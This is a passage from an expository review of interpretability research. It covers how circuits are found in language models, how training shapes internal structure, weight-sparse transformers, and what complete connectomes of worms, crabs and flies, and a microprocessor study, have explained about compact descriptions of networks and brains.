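Bushnaq and colleagues traced the whole computation behind one prediction. In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They found 150 subcomponents that matter for this prediction. Two routes contribute most. One carries information that the subject is female from "princess" to the position of "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other detects that "lost" is a verb and raises the probability of a pronoun after it. Removing a single subcomponent at the end of the first route changes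 the model's top prediction to "his".

A search without random or adversarial ablations finds only six subcomponents, nearly all on these two routes. With only these six switched on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they are not the whole mechanism. Under adversarial ablation of the other parts, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. The six raise the probability of "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

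The same thing happened with a prompt that requires the model to close an angle bracket. The search kept 158 subcomponents with adversarial ablation and 14 without it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on circuits underestimates their size for this reason. The number of parts in a circuit therefore depends on how harsh the test is. The smaller circuit is useful for understanding the main path of the computation, but anyone who plans to change other parts of the model needs the larger one, and nobody has yet explained what all of its parts do.

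Longer circuits are less of a problem for a compact account if different prompts share them. The search found 160 subcomponents for "The prince lost his crown", and 95 of these were also among the 150 for the princess prompt, at the same positions. There was also a six-part version of the prince circuit. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model predicted "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

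### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent's label is accurate, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and respond little or not at all to colons elsewhere. When they replaced the list $U_c$ of one of the six with a strong push towards the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

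To see how precise the edit was, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. When trained on ten examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons, but more in the model's behaviour overall. When trained on 947 examples, it caused less unwanted change on both measures. They say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent has the role they attributed to it, but it does not show that most behaviours can be changed so easily.

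### Whether the description is shorter than the network

For a single input, the description is much shorter than the network. The following calculations use the paper's figures but do not appear in the paper. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 205 subcomponents needed at one token position therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights. For someone who already has the full list of 9,972 subcomponents, naming one takes 13.3 bits, so about 2,700 bits are enough to identify the 205.

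The full list is another matter. If all 9,972 subcomponents belonged to attention matrices, they would hold about 15 million numbers, and if they all belonged to MLP matrices, about 38 million. The weights they describe lie between these limits. For the second layer, the paper's counts allow a closer estimate:

| | Subcomponents in use | Numbers in them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 386 | 0.6 million |
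| MLP matrices | 462 | 1.8 million |
| Whole layer | 848 | 2.4 million |

The list for this layer holds about a third as many numbers as the layer's 7.1 million weights. But this layer also has by far the fewest subcomponents, while the others have between 1,943 and 3,709 each. If the other layers had the same mix of attention and MLP subcomponents as this one, the list for all four layers would hold about 27.8 million numbers, almost exactly as many as there are weights.

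Some items would make the account longer. An exact version needs the remainder matrices, which have as many entries as the weights, although the entries are small. To state in advance which subcomponents an input needs, one also needs the network that predicts their importance. By the dimensions given in the paper, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself. (An experimenter could do without it by trying ablations on each input, which would be slow.)

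The full account may be shorter than a count of its numbers suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that rarely used subcomponents can be stated with less precision, so they take fewer bits than the count implies. Patterns among the subcomponents might also allow a shorter description of many at once, as the integral did for the middle layer of the modular addition networks. Without such patterns, the list remains long even in words. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each of 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words, for a total of about 80,000 words, the length of a novel. Nobody could rebuild the network from these labels, and a few of them miss part of what the subcomponent does.

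The description is thus short for each input but not clearly shorter in total than the weights. That is better than the transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, which is larger than the model. The result also reflects how Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that work together. They choose the groups that give the shortest descriptions of individual inputs, and leave out the length of the full list because it is stated only once and becomes negligible when spread over enough inputs. That is reasonable for explaining many separate predictions, but the length of the full list is what matters most in deciding whether the whole network has a compact account.

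Bushnaq and colleagues' method shortens the description of the weights in use, but they regard this as only a stand-in for their goal, a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps that combine the subcomponents' effects. They say the field has no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their graphs for the princess and bracket prompts show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. A rough first measurement suggests that most strong interactions occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few that interact with nearly all the others. If further measurements confirm this, the nonlinear steps may be easier to describe than the number of possible pairs of subcomponents suggests.

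Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. When they repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the subcomponents matched only loosely. The average similarity between a subcomponent and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated subcomponents score about 0.01. As with circuits, having many decompositions would matter less for compactness than for any claim that individual subcomponents are the network's own mechanisms.

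Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times as large as the decomposed model. The full list of subcomponents could become small relative to a larger network if the number of subcomponents grows more slowly than the number of weights, but if it grows just as fast, the list will stay about as long as the weights. Results from one small model cannot show which will happen.

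## How training makes internal structure orderly or disordered

The previous section's long list of subcomponents came from a model that had finished training. The list may be long because predicting text requires it, or only because of how that model happened to learn. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by comparing networks that behave alike but were produced in different ways.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

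Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made this comparison using networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the point's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every input. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so a researcher can look at every step of the computation.

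Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor picked the most interesting of 15 pictures, and a program randomly altered the networks that generated the chosen pictures to make the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. The results included a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

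Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent to copy these three pictures. They rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary stack of layers that performs exactly the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels. The resulting pictures look practically identical to the originals.

The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct neuron patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained copy shows no such symmetry until its output layer, and its neurons display irregular patchworks. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms draw the two halves of the skull when one could draw both, and entangled because mechanisms that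 should be independent interfere with one another.

The difference is easier to see in a weight sweep, which varies one weight, holds the others fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the apple network, a single weight swings the stem. Sweeps of the trained copies mostly distort the picture in meaningless ways or change several things together, such as the size of the apple and its stem.

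Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copies look disordered only because single neurons are the wrong units. Redescribing the skull copy's activations by the directions in which they vary most made them only slightly more orderly. The same contrast appeared in sweeps along random directions, which favour no particular choice of units, and in networks with only ReLU neurons. These checks don't rule out that a more sophisticated, non-linear redescription would reveal order in the copies.

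The pictures can't be the source of the disorder in the trained copy, because the evolved network's weights would have fitted the same architecture and drawn the same skull. The evolved network gives a compact account of what the copy draws, but it doesn't accurately describe how the copy draws it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can match on every observed output and still produce different outputs when someone intervenes on them.

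### What the pictures can say about larger networks

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning affects a network's internal structure. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they resembled a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start. The researchers don't think gradient descent is necessarily the cause. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with finished pictures as fixed targets, and obtained networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

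The comparison also favours the evolved networks for a reason that has little to do with the order of learning. Visitors chose among pictures produced by random changes to a network, so a network whose altered versions still looked good was more likely to have descendants. A weight sweep tests much the same property. The trained copies only had to match the pixels, and because they were trained on every pixel, a method that would work on unseen cases brought no advantage. The modular addition network, which was trained with weight decay on only 30% of the pairs, did become orderly under gradient descent.

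A single picture is also a poor stand-in for a language model's training data. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on a great many skulls might discover symmetry, or might only grow more disordered as its error fell, and they left that experiment to future work. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right with every kind of object. It may use one method of adding for all objects, or it may have separate methods that cover more cases than GPT-3's did.

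Studies of network internals have found evidence both for and against fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many local rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and squares B4 and C4 were occupied. The rules of Othello are much shorter than such a collection. But a network with a fixed number of layers can't replay a long game move by move, so it may need some of the local rules to work out the board in the steps it has. Claude 3.5 Haiku reused the same addition feature for journal volumes and astronomical tables, which is evidence against fracture.

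Suppose a network has to track ten independent variables, each with three possible states. It could store a probability for each of the 59,049 combinations, or two numbers for each variable, 20 in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers learn the second, more orderly kind of representation. The saving depends on the variables being independent, so this result is compatible with the disordered skull example.

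### Rewarding order during training

If disorder comes partly from what training rewards, a different reward should reduce it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to reconstruct the main network's activations after compressing them into a few numbers. The main network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

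where λ sets how much the reconstruction error counts. Regular activations are easier to compress, so they lower the second term. On the butterfly, gradient descent with this penalty produced more symmetrical neuron patterns than without it. The improvement depended on the random starting weights, however, and Sheppard and colleagues judged it by eye. The regularised networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

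The numbers come from a transformer that learned division modulo 97. Half of the runs with weight decay alone had reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems by 98,000 steps. Adding the best version of the penalty, applied to attention, cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the penalty cut the figure from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs with the penalty never reached that accuracy. The transformer trained with weight decay alone also ended up with regular patterns, so on this task the penalty brought order sooner but was not needed to produce it.

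Architecture may also matter. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds orderly solutions to Picbreeder pictures only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can restrict how many connections a language model has. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which discourages training from spreading one concept over many neurons.

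Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To extract the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training text. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right choice.

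The circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those the same procedure found in dense models with equal loss on ordinary code. When Gao and colleagues switched off only a task's circuit, performance on that task fell sharply.

The circuit for closing a quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the tasks, a string opens with a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark, and the model reads the two characters as one token. The circuit works in two steps:

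1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value a single one.

For example, if the second neuron gives 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head produces a number close to 1 or −1, and the output only has to depend on its sign. This description covers every prompt in the task, unlike an attribution graph.

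A circuit for closing nested lists detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two detections average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict that the model would close one bracket instead of two if a nested list was long enough, and they found that it did.

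### How much the small circuits explain

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and studied them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the model. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

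The extraction test is also fairly lenient. A stricter test replaces the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node with one from unrelated text instead of with its average, and Gao and colleagues found this much harder to pass. When Bushnaq and colleagues used harsher ablation, their circuits became much larger, so the count of 12 nodes may be too low for anyone who plans to change other parts of the model.

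*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of selected circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

A model can still be large even when its circuits are small. Ten million nonzero weights at 16 bits each take up 20 megabytes, not counting the data needed to record their positions. Gao and colleagues also gave their models a dense table of how likely each token is to follow every other token, so that the sparse weights would not have to store this. The table is easy to understand, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has about 4.2 million entries.

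### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear, and they consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

This extra compute is a poor measure of how much a network gains from being disordered. Much of it is due to hardware, since graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and lose most of their speed on scattered ones. On one common chip, the circuits for solid blocks are about 16 times as fast as those for everything else. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive, which better methods might avoid.

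One way to avoid the extra computation is to start from a finished dense model, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes to extract circuits by decomposing weights into sparse parts. In another approach, which they call bridges, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They then changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

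### A hidden algorithm or a different network

These results might mean that a dense model contains the same simple circuits in a tangled form, or that the constraint produces a different and weaker network. The bridges are modest evidence for the first explanation. They show that the dense model records the type of quotation mark in a form researchers can edit, but not that it obtains or uses this record through the same steps. Training had also pushed the two models to correspond. The bracket circuit provides more independent evidence, because dense models of similar ability with no bridge to the sparse one also made errors on long lists. Still, any method that averages over the text would fail on long lists, whatever its other steps.

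The picture networks are a reason not to assume that there is always a simple algorithm to find. The network trained to reproduce the skull could have represented the evolved solution but, as far as anyone can tell, does not contain it.

The evidence that simplicity weakens a network is mixed. At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights are easier to interpret but less capable. When Gao and colleagues made the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant, however, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. This result fits the conjecture of Elhage and colleagues that dense networks imitate larger, sparser ones, and it suggests that crowding causes part of the disorder.

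For a behaviour as simple as closing a quotation mark, a dense model probably works much like the sparse circuit, with the computation spread over more connections. Nobody has shown this for harder behaviours. Gao and colleagues expect that even a successful version of their method would produce extremely large circuits for harder behaviours, and they acknowledge that the way capable models perform complex tasks may have no simple description.

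## What complete wiring diagrams have explained about brains

In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete connectome of a roundworm. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The worm is the first place to look for evidence that a full map is enough to explain behaviour.

A connectome leaves out much of what the weights of an artificial network specify. It usually gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong their effect is, how each neuron responds to its inputs or, often, whether a connection excites or inhibits. Researchers must fill in these unknowns to calculate a brain's activity. A successful prediction is therefore stronger evidence that the wiring explains the activity if they measured or assumed the missing values than if they fitted them to the activity being predicted.

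### The worm's 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify the same ones in every individual. The original wiring map came from electron microscope images and had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), earlier attempts at a complete diagram had filled this gap by assuming, without justification, that a few neurons were typical of the rest.

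The map made the nervous system easier to summarise. Neurons with similar shapes and connections fall into 119 types, and most signals pass from sensory neurons through interneurons to the motor neurons that drive the muscles. Experimenters also used the map to choose which neurons to test. They killed neurons with a laser and found which ones the worm needs to back away from a touch on the head or speed up after a touch on the tail. By 2013, researchers had found a role for over 60% of the neuron types.

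Researchers knew much less about what individual connections do. The sensory neuron that detects a touch on the tail forms 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but the worm needs only one of those classes to respond to the touch. The sensory neuron connects to that class through two chemical synapses, which pass signals by releasing a transmitter, and two gap junctions, which let current flow directly from cell to cell. For a touch on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58. Early guesses from the wiring diagram about how information flows were largely wrong.

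The same wiring can support opposite behaviours. In the worm C. elegans, a sensory neuron called ADL responds to a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the chemical, while its gap junctions help to draw worms together. The gap junctions lead to a hub neuron, which a neuropeptide receptor can silence without blocking the chemical synapses. The worm has more than 100 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse, so an electron microscope doesn't reveal which neurons they reach.

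### Signals the wiring does not predict

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons could be activated with light and glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

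Randi and colleagues counted a pair as functionally connected if activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, whether directly or indirectly. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed this strict test. Directly wired pairs passed more often than others, but for a large fraction of them, the researchers were confident that activating one neuron had no effect on the other.

Signals also take indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to predict responses from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits. The predicted response sizes had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measured responses improved the agreement, but it was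 still poor. Within their simple model, then, no choice of connection strengths could make up for the information missing from the wiring diagram.

A wiring diagram leaves out signalling outside synapses, among other things. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants with a defect in releasing neuropeptides. Overall, signals in the mutants matched the wiring better than signals in normal worms did, but the match was still poor, so neuropeptides explain only some of the discrepancy.

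A better map could correct some of these errors. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) combines data on gene activity with tests of which neuropeptides act on which receptors to produce a draft map of the worm's signalling outside synapses. Researchers can also build models from measured signals. Randi and colleagues did this, and their model predicted which neurons tend to be active together without stimulation better than the wiring-based model did. But a table of responses for thousands of neuron pairs is a long description, and someone still has to work out what the responses have in common.

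The measurements are limited because the worms were immobile during recording and the genetic changes had made them sluggish, with an average speed at most a fifth of normal. Responses for the same pair of neurons also varied between trials and between animals. Some of the disagreement with the wiring may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares the measured responses with a newer simulation of a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement.

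### Many settings that give the same rhythm

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 27 neurons, produces the rhythms that move its stomach. Researchers worked out the ganglion's wiring by recording from the neurons, so they also know which connections are inhibitory. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of these rhythms, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Widely different combinations produced almost identical rhythms.

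The same wiring can also produce very different rhythms. Experimenters connected two of the crab's neurons through a computer that simulated inhibitory synapses, and the neurons took turns firing. Changing the strength of the simulated synapses, or of a single current in the neurons' membranes, greatly changed the length of the cycle.

If many settings produce the same rhythm, a compact account of the rhythm can leave out the exact settings. But a researcher who knows only the wiring and the rhythm can't tell which settings a particular animal has. So two crabs whose stomachs move the same way might respond differently to a drug that blocks one of the currents.

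Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to study whether wiring determines activity. The "teacher" network stands in for a brain with a known connectome. The "student" has the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties, and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the wiring often does not determine the activity, even in a network that performs a specific task, but that adding recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity. In other simulations, a network fitted to recordings from only some of a circuit's neurons, without its wiring, could end up with a different mechanism from the original.

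### A simulated fly brain with one free number

The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a simulation based almost entirely on this wiring. It predicted two simple behaviours well, although one might have expected it to fail given the results from the worm.

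All the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model follow the same rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if its inputs raise the voltage to −45. Each time it fires, it pushes the voltage of its targets up or down, depending on its predicted neurotransmitter, in proportion to the number of synapses it has on them. The team took the electrical properties from earlier studies, so the only number they were free to choose was the strength of a single synapse.

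Shiu and colleagues first tested their model of the fly brain on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its mouthpart, the proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

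They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in real flies:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model correctly predicted the result for 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting no extension would have been right for 92. The stronger evidence is that 10 of the 11 types the model picked out did cause extension, when only 14 of the 106 did.

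The model also made some new predictions. In it, Ir94e taste neurons made MN9 less active, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Even strong Ir94e activity did not silence MN9 when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both effects.

The second behaviour was grooming of the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons form similar numbers of synapses on the same interneuron, 103 from the first group and 78 from the second. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the interneuron strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. The direct synapse counts alone would not have suggested so large a difference. Three inhibitory neurons identified using the model may cancel the second group's effect, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested this explanation in flies.

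Of the model's 164 predictions that could be checked, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the set of 106 types. Several failures involved inhibitory neurons. In a real fly, inhibiting a neuron that normally holds back a behaviour can release that behaviour. The model can miss this effect because its neurons are silent until something activates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. Another failure involved a neuron that probably works through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

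These results are compatible with those from the worm, because Randi and colleagues set a much harder target. They compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would respond, or whether a fly would extend its proboscis, and they studied circuits that run from known sensory neurons to known outputs. They expect their method to do badly in circuits with a lot of signalling outside synapses, and they warn against trusting the absolute firing rates that the model predicts.

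In the simulation, strongly activating the sugar-sensing neurons made 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons fire. Shiu and colleagues found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could drive MN9 by themselves, and 14 of these were also necessary for its normal response at some level of sugar. Either list is a compact account of which parts matter for this feeding reflex. However, finding them required simulating the whole map, and nobody knows whether lists for memory or navigation would be as short.

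### Wiring combined with a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion and used training to estimate the unknown parameters. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The synapse counts came from electron microscopy, and gene activity data indicated which connections excite and which inhibit.

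This circuit repeats across the eye, so Lappalainen and colleagues gave all neurons of the same type the same properties. They had to fit only 734 numbers, two for each type of neuron and one for each type of connection. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate well over a million. They used gradient descent, and no recordings from flies, to choose the 734 numbers so that the network could detect motion in video clips. A small second network translated the neurons' activity into directions and speeds.

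Researchers trained 50 models of the fly's visual system from different starting values, selected the ten that performed the task best, and compared them with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 neuron types whose preference had been measured, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the fly's motion-detecting neurons, T4 and T5, respond selectively to particular directions of movement, while the neurons that feed into them do not.

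Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 parameters, the models predicted preferences for bright or dim light well, but not preferences for direction. When the models were trained on the task with only a coarse description of which cell types connect, their predictions were poor.

The best models also revealed the mechanism. A T4 neuron that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from above. A bright edge moving upward reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downward triggers the inhibition first, which then coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it. This account is short and agrees with experiments on flies. But researchers had long studied motion detection in flies, so they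 knew which task to train the models on and could recognise the mechanism.

The task alone doesn't always single out the right mechanism. The 50 models fell into three groups according to whether the T4 neurons that prefer upward motion in real flies preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group was best by a very small margin. A few recordings can settle what the wiring leaves open, because if an experimenter measured the direction these neurons prefer and discarded the models that didn't match, the remaining models would also be right about two types of neuron that feed into the T4 neurons.

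Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because the fly's neurons have few connections, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave a second network the same connections as the first, but not the connection strengths, then trained it on the same task and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80%. When the second network also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 regardless of the number of connections.

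The model by Lappalainen and colleagues is much shorter than a list of its connections, because 734 fitted numbers and a table of synapse counts between types replace 1.5 million separate strengths. The saving comes from the circuit repeating across the eye. The four subtypes of T4 could share one set of values without making the predictions worse, and so could the four subtypes of T5. But when the researchers merged all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another, the predictions became about as poor as those of models with random values. Brain regions without such a regular layout may not compress as well.

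### Predictions and newer models

Several claims based on the fly's wiring still need experimental tests. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, infers from the connections of six cell types that they help the fly see shapes by signalling the orientation of lines and edges. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) reports that in a simplified, linear model of the fly's brain, small groups of neurons operate almost independently of one another. If this is true of real flies, researchers could explain the brain one small circuit at a time. But other analyses of fly connectomes find short paths between almost any two neurons, which might let signals spread widely. Deciding between these possibilities requires experiments that activate or silence neurons.

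*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces the wiring behind a form of grooming in which the fly aims its legs at the spot on its head that something has touched. It reports that the circuit follows the layout of the head. This may allow a shorter description of the circuit, since a bristle's position would indicate much of its wiring.

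Maps of mammal brains still cover only small regions, and models of these regions rely on more than wiring. In the preprint *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. They combined wiring data with measurements of synapses and individual cells, then trained the model on recordings of responses to moving stripes. They report that it also reproduces responses to natural scenes and to contrasts not used in training. Because the model had already been fitted to activity from the same brain region, its success on new images is weaker evidence of what wiring alone can explain than the fly models provide.

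*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* (2026) uses the MICrONS dataset, which gives the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Artificial networks that start from this wiring and layout do better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. This suggests that the wiring is useful to a network that learns, but it doesn't explain what the mouse's own neurons compute.

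### A chip with a complete map and a known design

It is hard to tell whether neuroscientists have failed to find a compact account of a brain or whether none exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that certainly has a compact account, the MOS 6502 processor used in early computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Kording and Lillicrap later argued that large trained networks probably have no compact description.

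Engineers can describe this chip briefly. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds the contents of two registers. It then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. The adding unit consists of simpler adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors.

Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Because they knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, they could simulate the chip perfectly and run games on the simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

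One method sorts neurons into types by their connections. An earlier study applied it to part of the chip and sorted the transistors into several types, including one that controls the flow of data to and from three registers. Some of these types correspond to jobs on the chip. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groupings give no information about the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

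Jonas and Kording also ablated the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with brain cells. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. A few mattered for only one game. Someone who didn't know the design might have called the ones that mattered only for *Donkey Kong* the "*Donkey Kong* transistors", although they perform simple operations that aren't specific to that game. They also analysed the chip's activity in several ways, which revealed some structure in the data but not the chip's organisation.

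Together with the transistors' known behaviour, the map was a complete description that reproduced everything the chip does. The methods failed because they did not turn this description into the shorter one that engineers use. Similar methods could miss a compact account of a brain or a neural network. But the chip doesn't show that such an account exists, because engineers designed it in separate modules that people could understand.

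The tests also made the chip harder to understand than necessary, because each game uses many of its functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in this way, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. Researchers who study language models can come closer, for example by giving a model thousands of sums and nothing else.

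## Where the comparison between artificial networks and brains fails

Two arguments about circuit maps assume that brains and artificial networks have resisted a short account for the same reason. One is that circuit maps will not explain artificial networks, because researchers have had a nearly complete map of the wiring of the worm C. elegans for 40 years and still cannot predict from it how signals travel through the worm's head. The other is that nobody will be able to summarise a brain, because nobody can summarise a large trained network even though every weight is available.

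### Two inferences and their weak steps

A connectome can explain some behaviour, as it did for feeding and grooming in flies, so the argument from brains to networks starts from too strong a premise. Predictions for the worm failed partly because neuropeptides carry signals that the connectome leaves out. An artificial network has no such hidden channel, since its weights and operations produce all of its output. A connectome is therefore like a partial list of a network's weights, whereas a circuit map is an attempt to interpret the full list.

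A narrower version of the argument holds up better, since neuroscience methods did not reveal how the microprocessor was organised, even with a complete description of it. But that is a reason to doubt the methods, because a short account of the chip did exist.

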